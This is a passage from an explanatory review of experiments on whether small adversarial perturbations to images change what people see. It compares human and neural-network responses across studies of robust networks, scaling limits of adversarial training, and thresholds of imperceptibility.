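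In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed by up to 40 grey levels towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted class more than half the time, which poor image quality alone would not explain. This bias was statistically reliable only among the faster responses.

The upside-down control can't rule out that an upright perturbation hides a useful detail, such as a dog's snout. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, with 50 people recruited online. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with upside-down ones, so they accept that hidden details may explain part of the original effect.

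Elsayed and colleagues assumed the true class had not changed, because people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. If so, the perturbations caused people to make mistakes when they saw an image only briefly, and the claim that small perturbations preserve labels still held for most of the images.

### Two copies of the same photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller perturbations, of up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels, with no time limit. In three experimental designs, they showed people two altered copies of one 256 by 256 pixel photograph and asked which looked more like a named class. Both copies showed the same object, so people couldn't choose based on the object alone.

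| People | Photograph | The two perturbations | Excess over 50% (95% interval) | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | Of the named class | Towards that class, and away from it | 3 to 5 points | One copy may simply be sharper |
| 396 | Of another class | Towards the named class, and the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points | One copy may look more distorted |
| 389 | Of another class | Towards the named class, and towards a third class | 5 to 7 points | The question is odd |

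The third design gives the best evidence that the perturbations carry information about a particular class. People's answers to the same pair changed with the question, so they weren't just choosing the clearer or more distorted copy.

However, the effect is small. At 2 grey levels in the third design, people chose the copy favoured by the perturbation 52% of the time. A network not used to compute the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined some answers and the rest were random guesses, it determined about 4% of the people's answers and 71% of the network's.

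People also made relatively few errors when asked to classify a single altered image, even at 16 grey levels. Someone who must choose which of two omelettes looks more like a cat may decide based on a faint resemblance, but would still call both of them omelettes.

In a further experiment, 396 people compared perturbations from convolutional networks with perturbations from vision transformers, both aimed at the same class. The images were 384 by 384 pixels, and the perturbations were limited to 16 grey levels. People more often chose the transformers' version as the better match. The transformers' perturbations followed edges in the picture more closely, although edge strength correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16). This fits Menn and colleagues' finding that perturbations averaged over many networks contain faint shapes that people can recognise.

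### Perturbations from robust networks

The strongest effects on people come from perturbations computed against adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online and showed them 224 by 224 pixel photographs for 200 milliseconds each. After each photograph, participants chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or insect. The perturbations came from several versions of ResNet50 and had ℓ2 lengths of up to 30.

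Perturbations of length 30 from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. Perturbations of the same length from a network adversarially trained on perturbations of length 3 changed about 90% of answers. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

People could not answer "none of these", so the 90% may include pictures in which they recognised nothing. In a second test that addresses this, Gaziv and colleagues aimed the perturbation at a particular category, and people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same length made by blending in part of a real photograph of the target category had practically no effect.

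The difference probably comes from the faint patterns that ordinary networks rely on. A robust network doesn't respond to most of them, so the search has to alter larger features that people also use. People still typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network did for the same rate of changed answers.

Whether a perturbation of length 30 is small depends on what you compare it with. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 doesn't stop people recognising the object. But a perturbation of this length changes each pixel value by 20 grey levels if it is spread evenly, and is enough to draw a small animal if it is concentrated in one place.

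For many photographs, the experiment refutes the label-preservation claim at a perturbation length of 30, but not at the limits used in most benchmarks. With the most effective network, people began to choose the target category more than 10% of the time at a length of 9. At this image size, the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows a length of at most 6.1, and 8/255 allows at most 12.2.

Robust networks can find changes that matter to people, but their decision boundaries don't always match people's. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. These pictures weren't small perturbations of photographs. Sixty people chose between the two classifiers' answers with no time limit, with ten people judging each picture.

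Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because two classifiers gave opposite answers on every picture and exactly one of them matched each person's choice. The figures therefore show only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

A more informative comparison used 17 other robust classifiers, which agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that classifiers with higher robust accuracy agreed with people more. They point out that adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only close to the training images, and these pictures could be farther away.

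### How far could more computation go?

If a permitted perturbation can change an image's true class, we should not expect any classifier to reach 100% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues studied this limit by measuring how robust accuracy grows with computation and by asking people to label the images that their best network got wrong.

For the first part, they adversarially trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. Seven settings of their image generators supplied images of different quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. For artificial images of perfect quality, one version is

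loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. They converted the loss to accuracy under attack at 8/255 with a straight line, roughly 1.257 − 0.75 × loss.

With 300 million weights and 100 million perfect images, the first term is 0.06 and the second is 0.14. The total loss is 0.68, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%. Unlimited weights and images would remove the first two terms but leave a loss of 0.48, so accuracy would level off at about 90%.

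The scaling laws also showed that the previous best network was too large for its amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million artificial examples, some of them repeated, mixed with real CIFAR-10 images. The network reached 73.7% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record, though later networks have slightly surpassed it.

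They estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That would take 25,000 modern AI chips about 3,000 years, and by their formula it is about 700 million times the computation for their record network.

An extrapolation this long is sensitive to the choice of formula. Another formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted has a remaining loss of 0.52, which converts to an accuracy of 87%. With images from one of their best generators instead of perfect ones, the first formula levels off at about 84%. These limits are specific to one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could have a higher limit. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is good evidence that scaling up the current method is impractical, but it doesn't show that the task itself requires that much computation.

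### Three people and very small pictures

In the human study described earlier, about 7% of the test images no longer matched their original label after the attack. The more widely quoted figure of about 10% comes from a different calculation.

Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would recognise all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly. The three people in the study recognised an average of about 1,675 of the other 2,629, which gives a total of 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.5%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 85.3%.

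The human figure is close to the 90% limit from the scaling law, but this is weaker support than it seems because nobody in the study labelled the 7,371 easier images. People also missed more than a tenth of the difficult images before the attack. By the same calculation, they would score about 97% without any attack, so the perturbations don't account for about 3 of the missing 9.5 points.

The attack also targeted the network, not the people. A search guided by changes in a person's answers might find perturbations that mislead people more often. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't describe how people would perform under an attack on human vision.

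The study shows that some perturbations within the standard CIFAR-10 limit change what people see. It relied on only three people, all from the research team, so it can't establish how common these perturbations are. It also doesn't show how common they are in larger images. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, an animal's head may be only a few pixels wide, so faint changes to those pixels can redraw it. A larger photograph shows the head in more detail, but the same limit per pixel also lets an attacker alter all of that detail.

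Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that larger images don't remove the problem, though their perturbations were larger than the usual limits allow. Bartoldson and colleagues say that other benchmarks need their own tests. They also found that the weaker search used in training can turn a picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still label that picture "horse", so it may teach the network some wrong answers.

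### Can people guess what the network saw?

Researchers also dispute a separate question, whether people can work out a network's mistaken answer. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments, mostly with about 200 people each. In the first, people saw abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a bagel. When choosing between the network's label and a random alternative, they chose the network's 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people did better than chance.

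Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this last figure counts people and so doesn't show how rarely each one agreed with the network. On average, people matched the network's label on only 10% of the patterns, compared with the 2% expected from guessing. Under Zhou and Firestone's way of counting, even people choosing at random would have shown 45% agreement.

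Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments. With four randomly chosen labels, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the pattern, such as an orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also made patterns resembling television static to fool two ImageNet networks, and people agreed with the networks' labels for these only at chance. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels.

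Most of these images were artificial patterns, so they are weak evidence about small changes to ordinary pictures. One of Zhou and Firestone's experiments used altered handwritten digits from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Participants had to say which other digit the network had labeled each image as. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that participants were right 16% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

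Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody takes it for one. They didn't claim that people mistook the images for real objects, and they doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' altered panda. They disagree with Dujmović and colleagues mainly about how closely networks resemble human vision, and either side could be right without the true class of the images having changed.

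### What does "imperceptible" mean when measured?

Bartoldson and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 benchmark as a test of imperceptible perturbations, but their study shows that some of these perturbations change what people see. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested directly whether people notice perturbations. They showed 330 people 50 bird images each, at 224 by 224 pixels, and asked whether each image had been altered. The set contained ten photographs, each in its original form and with perturbations of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels.

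People had seen examples beforehand, so they knew what to look for. They mostly missed changes of 1 grey level, noticed changes of 4 more than half the time, and noticed changes of 8 over 80% of the time. An ordinary ResNet50's accuracy on the same kind of images fell from 73.7% to 0.15% at 1 grey level. A perturbation that people usually miss can therefore make an ordinary network misclassify almost every image, but the limits of 4/255 and 8/255 used to test robust networks often allow visible changes.

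The next table lists the main results in order of perturbation size. Each size is the upper limit on the change to any pixel value, except for Gaziv and colleagues' figure, which is an average.

| Grey levels | Image width in pixels | What people had to do | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | Say whether an image was altered | Mostly missed | Redgrave and Czajka |
| 2 | 256 | Choose between two altered copies | 52% followed the perturbation | Veerabadran and colleagues |
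| 8 | 224 | Say whether an image was altered | Over 80% noticed | Redgrave and Czajka |
| 8 | 32 | Name the object, one of ten classes | About 7% of the test set no longer fitted its label | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 16 | 256 | Classify a single image | Few errors | Veerabadran and colleagues |
| About 20, ordinary network | 224 | Name the object, one of nine classes | Almost no change | Gaziv and colleagues |
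| About 20, robust network | 224 | Name the object, one of nine classes | About 90% of answers changed | Gaziv and colleagues |

People can notice a perturbation, be influenced by it, or give the picture a different name. These are different effects, and no single perturbation size separates them. People can see a perturbation of 16 grey levels and still name the object correctly, while a change of 8 grey levels can alter the class of a tiny picture. The two results from Gaziv and colleagues differ only in the network that generated the perturbation.

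People also differ in how they classify images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, a 2025 paper on images near networks' decision boundaries, reports that adjusting a network to one person's answers improved its predictions by about 2%. A perturbation could therefore change an image's class for one viewer but not for another.

A claim that a perturbation is imperceptible therefore needs a test with the same images and viewing conditions. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which uses brain scans to study perturbations, reports a pilot experiment of this kind. The experiment confirmed that the small perturbations used in most of the analysis were below the level at which people detect noise.

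In the strictest test, people compare the original and altered images directly, with unlimited time. If they could detect no difference, they would have no basis for naming the two images differently, so the label-preservation claim can fail only for perturbations that affect people in some way. In Veerabadran and colleagues' comparisons, even perturbations of 2 grey levels had a small effect.
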